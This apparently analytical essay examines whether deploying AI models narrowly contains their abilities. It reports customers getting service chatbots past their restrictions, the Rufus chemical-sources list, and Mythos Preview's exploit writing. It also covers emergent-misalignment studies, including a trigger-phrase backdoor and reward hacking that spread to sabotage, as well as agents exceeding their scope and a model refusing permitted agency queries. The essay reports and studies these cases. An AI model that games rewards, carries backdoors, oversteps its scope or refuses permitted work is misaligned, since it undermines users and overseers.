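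An assistant with no tools can still harm the shop, because people may treat its text as the company's word. In December 2023 a sales bot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in California agreed to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, according to Fast Company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of such promises, argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells people. It also cites a customer who ordered more than £8,000 of goods after a chatbot invented an 80 per cent discount, but that example comes from an anonymous Reddit post, so the Air Canada case is better evidence.

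### Service bots that did unrelated work

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It couldn't help him or connect him to a person, but it told a joke, wrote a poem about how useless it was, and swore after saying it was not allowed to (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A University of Sydney article, *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), blames inadequate oversight, both at DPD and at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain whose assistant talked about its family. But Woolworths traced the family talk to a script that its own people had written to make the assistant more personable, so the assistant had not got around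 a restriction.

The clothing company Gap's chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany in an incident that Chai's *The Gap incident* dates to December 2025. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that Sierra, the start-up whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's explanation that someone had been trying to get past the restrictions on more than a dozen of its clients' assistants. Sierra said its detection system had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where the restrictions had been "inadvertently misconfigured". It has since corrected the settings. The admission comes from Sierra, and neither The Information nor EMARKETER quotes Gap.

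A reporter for The Information then tried two other companies' chatbots. Glean sells AI search software, and its chatbot recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 and answered medical and legal questions about a guest who might get hurt. AutoRabit makes tools for software developers, and its chatbot gave advice on doses of magic mushrooms. These tests are small, but they are better evidence than a viral post because the reporter ran them himself.

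Several people have reported that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, does work unrelated to shopping. According to Fast Company, researchers found that it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but produced a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals. Researchers at Lasso Security reported that it would answer almost any question, at Amazon's expense. Users on Reddit said they had obtained free and unrestricted use of the underlying model, which they identified as Anthropic's Claude. "Unrestricted" is probably too strong, because the model developer's own training and filters may still apply when a shop's instructions fail. In March 2026 Ian Jacobs, an industry analyst, gave CX Foundation another example of Rufus going off-topic. Neither publication reports a response from Amazon. The general finding seems sound, since researchers, users and an analyst all describe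 the same behaviour, but the Reddit claims about how the assistant works are less certain.

The two best-known stories of 2026 are much weaker evidence. Posts about Pepper, Chipotle's service bot, claimed that it had answered coding questions. CX Foundation treats this as fact and adds that Chipotle fixed the problem, but its source is a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, which the same article lists among the companies selling tools to test AI agents. A Chipotle spokesperson said that the posted image was Photoshopped and that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor can write code. Gizmodo later reported, drawing on an interview with one of the developers involved, that developers had used Pepper for coding and that Chipotle then changed the product to stop them. Its article does not mention the denial. If the company's version is correct, Pepper is narrow AI and had no coding ability to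 restrict.

Posts claimed that McDonald's assistant would debug Python programs, and all of them used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that McDonald's believed the images were fraudulent. The denial is also weak because it is anonymous, but the image is the only support for the claim, so the story should not count as evidence.

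The DPD and Gap cases and the reporter's tests show that a service bot can have abilities far outside its job and that customers sometimes reach them. They don't show how often this happens, because people don't post videos of chatbots that stay on task. Sierra's count is one of the few hints about failed attempts, but it is the company's own figure, given while it was explaining a failure. The harm in these cases was also slight. CX Foundation suggests that such an incident becomes a serious trust problem only if it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Gap's chatbot embarrassed the company, and Rufus's list of chemical sources is the only reported answer that comes near the kind of danger the larger argument is about.

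### Felten's computer and Kling's language

The idea that nobody can build a nearly general machine is older than these products. In 2002, a participant at a conference in Washington described the political mood there, which was that the general-purpose computer threatened copyright and even "our entire future". The computer scientist Edward Felten responded with *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that there is nothing in between a general-purpose computer, which can do everything that every other computer can do, and a special-purpose device, which can do only a tiny fraction of the interesting computations.

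Felten said he didn't know how to explain this to people without technical training, and asked his readers for help. In *Kling: The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Language*, he picked Arnold Kling's suggestion, which compared a limited-purpose computer to a spoken language that can express only some thoughts. Felten thought the analogy was nearly perfect because a computer's instruction set, the list of basic operations its processor can carry out, really is a language.

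Suppose a designer leaves multiplication out of a computer's instruction set. A programmer can still work out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times, so the computer is slower but has lost no ability. To prevent multiplication, the designer would have to remove addition and everything a programmer could use to rebuild addition, and hardly any other program would then run. Alan Turing proved the general result in 1936, when he showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, provided it receives a description of that machine. A handful of basic operations is enough to carry out any computation that a real computer's memory and time allow.

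No comparable theorem covers language models. A model that can explain a refund policy may or may not be able to plan a chemical synthesis, depending on its size and training, and someone has to test it to find out. Felten said there was no middle ground for computers, but there is one for models. Some write passable code but are poor at chemistry, and Michaud and colleagues pruned a small network until they could no longer recover a skill they had set out to remove. Kling's analogy has a related problem, because a language can express thoughts that many of its speakers could not have. English can express a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but very few English speakers could write one down. Similarly, a model might be able to process any sentence a customer typed and still be unable to do chemistry.

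The analogy is more convincing for topic filters. A shop that wants its assistant to discuss only furniture, in ordinary English, wants something close to a language that can express only some thoughts. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and words that are harmless in one message may be harmful in another.

Felten's argument covers what a machine can compute but leaves out restrictions on what a particular person can get it to compute. Games consoles and many phones have such restrictions. They contain general-purpose processors, but the manufacturer's software runs only approved programs. Some owners get past the lock, but most never try, so a console can have a fully general processor and still be quite limited for nearly everyone who owns one.

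A console's lock is easier to trust than a topic filter because it can check a digital signature, a code that only the approving company can produce for a given program. The signature is either valid or invalid, while a filter has to judge what a sentence means. Among the shop's restrictions, the server's check on who placed an order is most like the console's lock, and it is easier to trust for the same reason.

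### Removing a tool and removing an ability

Removing the label tool doesn't change the model, but it stops a dishonest customer from using the assistant to get free labels, provided the assistant has no other way to get them. With an open web connection and a means of payment, it might buy a label directly from the courier. Agents have sometimes gone beyond their assigned scope, so withholding access is safer than granting it and forbidding its use.

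The shop can't prevent harm from malware by taking away more of the assistant's tools and connections, because the person who asked for the program can run it on their own computer. The same is true whenever the harmful product is information. Usage limits and identity checks may reduce how many people ask or how much they get. Otherwise, the shop has only its instructions and its topic filter to keep the assistant from answering, and both failed in the confirmed cases. Any further protection has to come from the developer, who can add filters, train the model to refuse, or try to delete the ability from the weights, a technique called unlearning.

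Premise 2 therefore gives little support to the strong conclusion that narrow deployment offers no protection. Leaving out a tool can completely prevent a harm even when the model keeps every ability, and an imperfect filter still stops some people. The weak conclusion, that narrow deployment does not sufficiently contain the model's capabilities, follows if we add only that people can reach some of the abilities left in the model. Customers with no special access have already done so.

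## Whether ability learned in one domain extends to others

The service bots that answered off-topic questions could do so because developers had trained the underlying models on text about almost everything. Premise 3 is the further claim that ability gained in one domain often extends to others. If so, training a model for one kind of work may also make it good at other kinds, and giving each job its own model will not reliably limit each model to the abilities its job needs.

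A model may have a broad range of abilities because its training was broad, or because training in one domain improved its performance in another, which is called transfer. If a furniture shop's AI assistant answers a customer in French, and its training data included plenty of French, broad training explains the ability, and anyone can confirm the ability by testing it. If extra training on refund arithmetic made the model better at planning delivery routes, that would be transfer. A good score at route planning does not establish transfer, because the model may have been just as good before the extra training. Researchers have to test the same model before and after the extra training, on tasks that the training left out.

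Or suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on curt replies to refund requests, and it becomes rude about everything. The model could already be rude when asked, so the fine-tuning changed its disposition (its tendency to behave in a certain way) rather than its ability. Evaluators can test for such a change by counting how often the behaviour appears unprompted before and after fine-tuning.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

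Researchers who study transfer often train models on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They usually compare two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and the training algorithm rewards those that reach the right answer.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) used reinforcement learning and imitation to train versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's reasoning in other subjects, and raised its scores on nearly all the tests that involve little reasoning. On those tests, the versions trained by imitation did no better than the original model or did worse. Reinforcement learning beat imitation by 17.1 per cent on a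 programming test and by 1.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) cites earlier findings that training a model on maths, whether by reinforcement learning or imitation, makes it worse at tasks that involve little reasoning. In the paper's own comparison, reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation, but gains outside mathematics remained limited.

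In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B the same kind of training on 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million attempted solutions per model. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task.

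Imitation made Gemma worse in every other area tested. Qwen also got worse in most areas, but on the hardest GPQA questions the version trained by imitation beat the ones trained by reinforcement. In the earlier experiment, the small difference on GPQA went the other way, even though both experiments started from Qwen3-14B.

One weakness in the comparison between Qwen and Gemma is that the Qwen model had only been pre-trained, while the Gemma model had also been trained to follow instructions. Gemma may have had more ability to lose, so the difference between them may not come from the model family.

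### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues think that training mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after its reinforcement learning on mathematics, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used one based on binary search in all 16 answers. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used on the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, and others may be rare ones that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers.

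They also built a mathematical model in which a network first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem, the central result is:

new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (factor by which training changed it)^c

The chances on the left and right are for a new problem, and the factor in brackets comes from the training problem. The exponent c measures how similar the network's internal descriptions of the two problems are. With many training problems, the factors multiply together.

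Suppose a network starts out equally likely to use algebra or trial and error, and training on one problem multiplies the probability of algebra by 1.8, to 90 per cent, and that of trial and error by 0.2, to 10 per cent. On a new problem with c = 1, the network will also choose algebra 90 per cent of the time. With c = 0, the split stays at 50 to 50. With c = 0.5, we take the square roots of the two factors and rescale the results to sum to 100 per cent, which gives a split of 75 to 25. In that case the network has improved at the new problem without practising on it if the problem needs algebra, but picks the right approach half as often as before if it needs trial and error.

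Shared features determine how far a preference carries over, but whether it helps depends on whether the new task rewards the same strategies. The mathematical model also suggests that imitation does more damage because it strengthens only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to right answers. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, which would explain why they suited Qwen better than Gemma. The mathematical model relies on strong simplifications, such as features that training never alters. It fits the experiments qualitatively, but other explanations might fit them too.

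### Better odds or new abilities

A model may score higher in another domain because it succeeds more often at problems it could already solve, not because it can solve new ones. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. A model that solves a problem once in every 200 attempts on average will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

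Cheng and colleagues most often saw the score on the first try rise and the score over 1,024 tries fall, especially in mathematics. The training made the model more reliable, but the model lost some solutions that it could occasionally find before. One exception was BoxNet, a task from a collection called Reasoning Gym. The original Qwen model rarely solved it, but maths training raised the model's first-try score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its score over 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 per cent. Gemma's first-try score on the same task fell, while its score over many tries rose.

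If a capability is what a model can do when someone makes a competent effort, the score over many tries is closer to what matters for containment, at least where the user can recognise a success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can tell, because the attack either works or fails.

These experiments support a modest version of premise 3. Training a model in one domain can improve its performance in another, but it may also worsen it, and so far nobody can reliably predict which from the training data alone. All three experiments are small. Frontier companies train much larger models on many domains at once and publish little about it.

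### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The most discussed case of possible transfer is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, describes how the model finds vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and writes exploits (code that uses them). The company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

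According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, nearly all of the 181 successful runs used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do. Mythos Preview could still exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a large improvement. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

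Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. If they are right, this is an important case of ability extending beyond what a developer aimed for.

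Repairing software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, so going from one to the other is a shorter step than going from mathematics to chemistry. Anthropic also trained the model on a large amount of public web text, which presumably includes years of articles about security flaws, so the model probably already knew something about the subject. General training may have taught it to use what it had read, in which case its hacking skill is partly a product of broad training.

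A developer could also truthfully say that it didn't "explicitly" train a model to write exploits, even if some of the model's programming exercises involved finding security flaws. The system card describes the sources of training data in general terms but doesn't list the tasks the company used for reinforcement learning.

### Signs of a general improvement

The model did improve in many areas at once, as Anthropic's explanation requires. These are some of the scores in the system card.

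| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Difficult software repairs | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws | 67% | 83% |

The gain on CyberGym is smaller than the gain on software repairs and much smaller than the gain in mathematics, so security does not stand out on these figures alone. The unusually large gain was in writing exploits.

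A general improvement could still produce a leap like that, because an exploit requires many steps in a row and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes 15 steps. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 200, while a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish 46 per cent of its attempts. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore make a model that looked incapable look expert. AISI's results show a similar pattern. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, but only Mythos Preview ever completed all 32.

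### The case for direct training

The rival explanation is that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, and that this training accounts for most of the improvement. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked and reward the model accordingly. There is also plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already ran its models through automated hacking tests, which it could have adapted for training. Targeted practice is also a common reason for a model's sudden improvement in one skill.

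No public document shows that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview this way, and the company's own statement suggests it did not. The hypothesis is plausible because such training should work well, which is a reason to ask for more information but not evidence that the training took place.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing, and Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. After its release, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits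 to search for them. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The model improved a lot at writing exploits and less at finding flaws. Anthropic may have trained it on exploits, but a general gain in ability could have produced the same pattern, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and left less room for improvement. Epoch AI measured the size of the improvement but did not try to establish its cause.

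### What Anthropic's later models add

Opus 4.7 gives some indirect evidence that a model's general ability can improve without a similar improvement in hacking. Anthropic tried to hold back the model's hacking skills, and ITPro quotes its statement that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises the result as a model ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in security.

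The comparison with Opus 5 is more informative. Anthropic describes that model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and says that any skill it has at them probably reflects general gains. SecurityWeek reports that on Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, but was considerably worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic says this is the intended result of not training the model directly on offensive tasks. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the model roughly matched Mythos 5 in many other evaluations and sometimes beat it, and attributes part of the gap in hacking to the training that Anthropic left out. The later Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost all the security tests that Anthropic reported for it, including the Firefox test.

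The two models perform alike on most tasks but are not equally good at writing exploits, which suggests that general ability is not all that matters. Direct training is an obvious possible explanation, though the models surely differ in other ways too, and Anthropic has not said what Mythos 5 practised on. Finding flaws seems to come with general programming ability, while writing exploits reliably may need separate practice. If so, Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is easier to believe for finding flaws than for writing exploits.

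A few pieces of information would settle most of this:

- A list of the tasks in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, with the share that involved finding or exploiting security flaws, would show what "explicitly" excludes.
- Scores from versions saved during training would show when the leap happened. If exploit writing improved while the model was practising ordinary programming, that would be strong evidence of transfer.
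- A controlled comparison would be better still. Anthropic could take one pre-trained model, put one copy through the full later training and another through the same training without any security tasks, and test both.

The company could let outside reviewers examine the security training without publishing all of it. Anthropic did something similar when it attributed its models' faster improvement to particular advances by its human researchers. It kept those advances secret but described them in more detail to outside reviewers.

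Whether hacking skill comes with programming skill matters most to developers. If it does, a company cannot offer an excellent programming model that is not also good at hacking, unless it finds a way to remove the hacking skill. If writing exploits instead requires its own training, the company can leave that training out.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

One experiment is often taken as proof that narrow training has broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples expressed hostility or discussed ethics.

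The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model prompts unrelated to programming. In one, the user said they were bored. Others asked for quick ways to make money or what the model would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model recommended dangerous or illegal acts, praised notorious dictators or said that AI should enslave humanity. A second language model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers had picked those eight partly because they produced striking answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

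The controls rule out some simple explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code had almost no such effect, so code training alone was not responsible. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code also stayed harmless when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. This suggests that the model learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions.

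In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have noticed nothing wrong.

Other groups soon found the same effect with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A team at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming exercises during reinforcement learning then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage.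 When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop, which fits the result with the security class.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Pre-training data contain many villains and bad advisers, and imitating one is a simple way to fit thousands of examples of quiet sabotage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. So little training probably could not have undone the change if the model had acquired a large body of new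 knowledge.

None of these tests shows a gain in ability. GPT-4o could have written all of those hostile answers before the fine-tuning if asked to play a villain in a story. The questions measured how often harmful answers appeared, and none required a skill that the original model lacked. To show that ability had spread, the fine-tuned model would have to do tasks that the original model failed even with a competent effort, such as difficult hacking challenges. Emergent misalignment is therefore poor evidence for premise 3.

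It is still a reason to be careful with narrow products. If the furniture shop fine-tuned its model on past replies that routinely misled customers about their right to a refund, the model's behavior might also change on other subjects. A test that covered only refund questions could miss that change.

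## How systems come to be used outside their original purpose

A model's abilities spread beyond one product only when they are put to another use. Premise 4 is that people and firms have the means and the motive to repurpose them. The strength of the evidence depends on who makes the change. In some recent incidents, the AI system itself went beyond its task without anyone telling it to.

### Function creep, misuse and accident

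Suppose the furniture shop's assistant at first only answers questions about deliveries and returns. In March the manager asks it for a weekly summary of complaints. In June he has it list the customers who return the most furniture, and in September he tells it to offer those customers store credit before it mentions a refund. Each change is small, but by autumn the shop is using its help desk to judge customers' honesty, which nobody there had proposed.

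Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines the term as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The system ends up doing a different kind of thing, but each step looks like more of the same, so people who might have objected never get an obvious moment to do so. Hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, according to the paper's abstract in The Living Library, but few ask why an expansion is called function creep rather than innovation. Under Koops's definition, a new use that a company openly announces for its product would usually not count as function creep.

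Function creep differs from misuse and accidents because people choose each step without choosing the overall result. In misuse, someone knowingly breaks a rule, as when an employee uses the assistant's access to orders to find a former partner's address. In an accident, nobody chooses the outcome. A faulty permission setting, for instance, might let customers read each other's orders.

General models make it easier to use a system beyond its original purpose, because a shop can add a task by writing another sentence in the model's instructions, without anyone's approval. If the task required a new classifier, somebody would have to approve the money and might ask whether the shop should do the task at all.

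### Users

Studies of how people use ChatGPT and the Claude chat app show how many uses people find for a general model when the product doesn't confine them to one. These studies can't measure repurposing, because neither product has a narrow purpose.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers a 0.1 per cent sample of people who opened individual accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. A classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories of task. Six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many categories as in their first 28 days and were sending 50 per cent more messages a day. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every category a person had ever tried, and that total, unlike the number of daily messages, could not fall.

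OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that the most common uses of ChatGPT were practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Making and analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8 per cent of messages and was growing fastest. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. The latest edition of the data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

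The work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from about 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent a year later, according to an earlier OpenAI study reported by Gizmodo. The study also found that only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by what the model produced. Explanations made up 17 per cent, documents and reports 15 per cent, and guidance 11 per cent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. People often wanted the same kind of output for different reasons. About 42 per cent of translations were for work and 44 per cent were personal, and plans could be content strategies or workout schedules. Personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Use also seems to be getting less concentrated in a few tasks. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic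 Economic Index Shows Claude Usage Diversifying Across Lower Wage Tasks* (2026), a second-hand summary of an earlier edition, reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 per cent of traffic in November 2025 to 19 per cent in February 2026.

Each company measured its own product with its own classifier, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. But both cover a very large number of people who know from experience that a language model can do many things. When these people find one inside a narrow product, some will try it on other tasks, as the customers who got unrelated work out of service bots did.

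Anthropic's data also show that some people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write blog posts. The median session of this kind contains one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth for a blog post written in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. These users apparently found the coding tool a convenient way to hand over writing.

### Developers

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for software development, a field in which people can check AI output fairly easily. By June 2026 people were also using it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report. (All six authors list OpenAI among their affiliations.)

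A coding agent needs permission to read a folder of files, run programs and write new files. An agent that compares forty contracts for a lawyer or works through an accountant's spreadsheets needs the same permissions. OpenAI could therefore adapt Codex for office workers without starting again. It put stronger models into Codex, launched desktop apps and released an update for knowledge work.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users at the start of June, of whom about 20 per cent, or roughly a million, were knowledge workers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers using Codex through organisations had grown 189-fold since August 2025. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of enterprise users grew 108-fold in legal work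 from February, compared with fivefold in engineering.

Multiples this large usually start from a very small number. In the 28 days before Johnston and colleagues took their measurements, fewer than 1 per cent of active users on individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent on organisational accounts. Software work was still the largest category in every group. Codex is therefore spreading quickly to office work, but most of OpenAI's customers had not yet taken part in that spread.

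More than a quarter of what OpenAI's own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, much of which they would previously have needed a specialist for.

OpenAI announced these changes, so from its side this was ordinary product expansion, but a customer may see it differently. Suppose a company approved Codex for its programmers after checking how it handled source code, and the legal department then began giving Codex confidential contracts. That would be function creep, even though OpenAI had hidden nothing. OpenAI chose the narrow purpose itself and dropped it once a wider market looked attractive. Anyone who relies on a product staying narrow is therefore relying on the developer's commercial plans as well as the product's restrictions.

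### Customers: Claude and the US military

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a general-purpose commercial model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this led to a dispute with Anthropic. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used the technology in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

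Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for the military. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic set these limits by contract, but had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or possibly use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal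 agency to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

The department's position is that the military decides how to use its tools, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about who decides, since the department wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain about its own operations.

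Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to do only what is lawful would permit more than it appears to. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

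In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF argues that Congress should set the limits on surveillance by law. It thinks Americans' privacy should not depend on closed negotiations between the military and an AI company.

Each side has won one court ruling. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in one of the two statutes. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that this law does not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),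 the government had cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The evidence about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

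According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also found that Claude's training could constrain the department even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Unlike a contract term, a refusal learned in training is part of the weights the customer receives.

The second designation is still in force despite the victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted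 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

For premise 4, the military's adoption of Claude is stronger evidence than the usage studies. The military used a commercial model for work far removed from answering shoppers' questions, then tried to replace the list of permitted purposes with a single requirement that its use be lawful. But the developer agreed to nearly all of this and built special versions for it. The contract also had some effect, since the department fought at length to remove two sentences.

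### Attackers, and a narrow tool turned around

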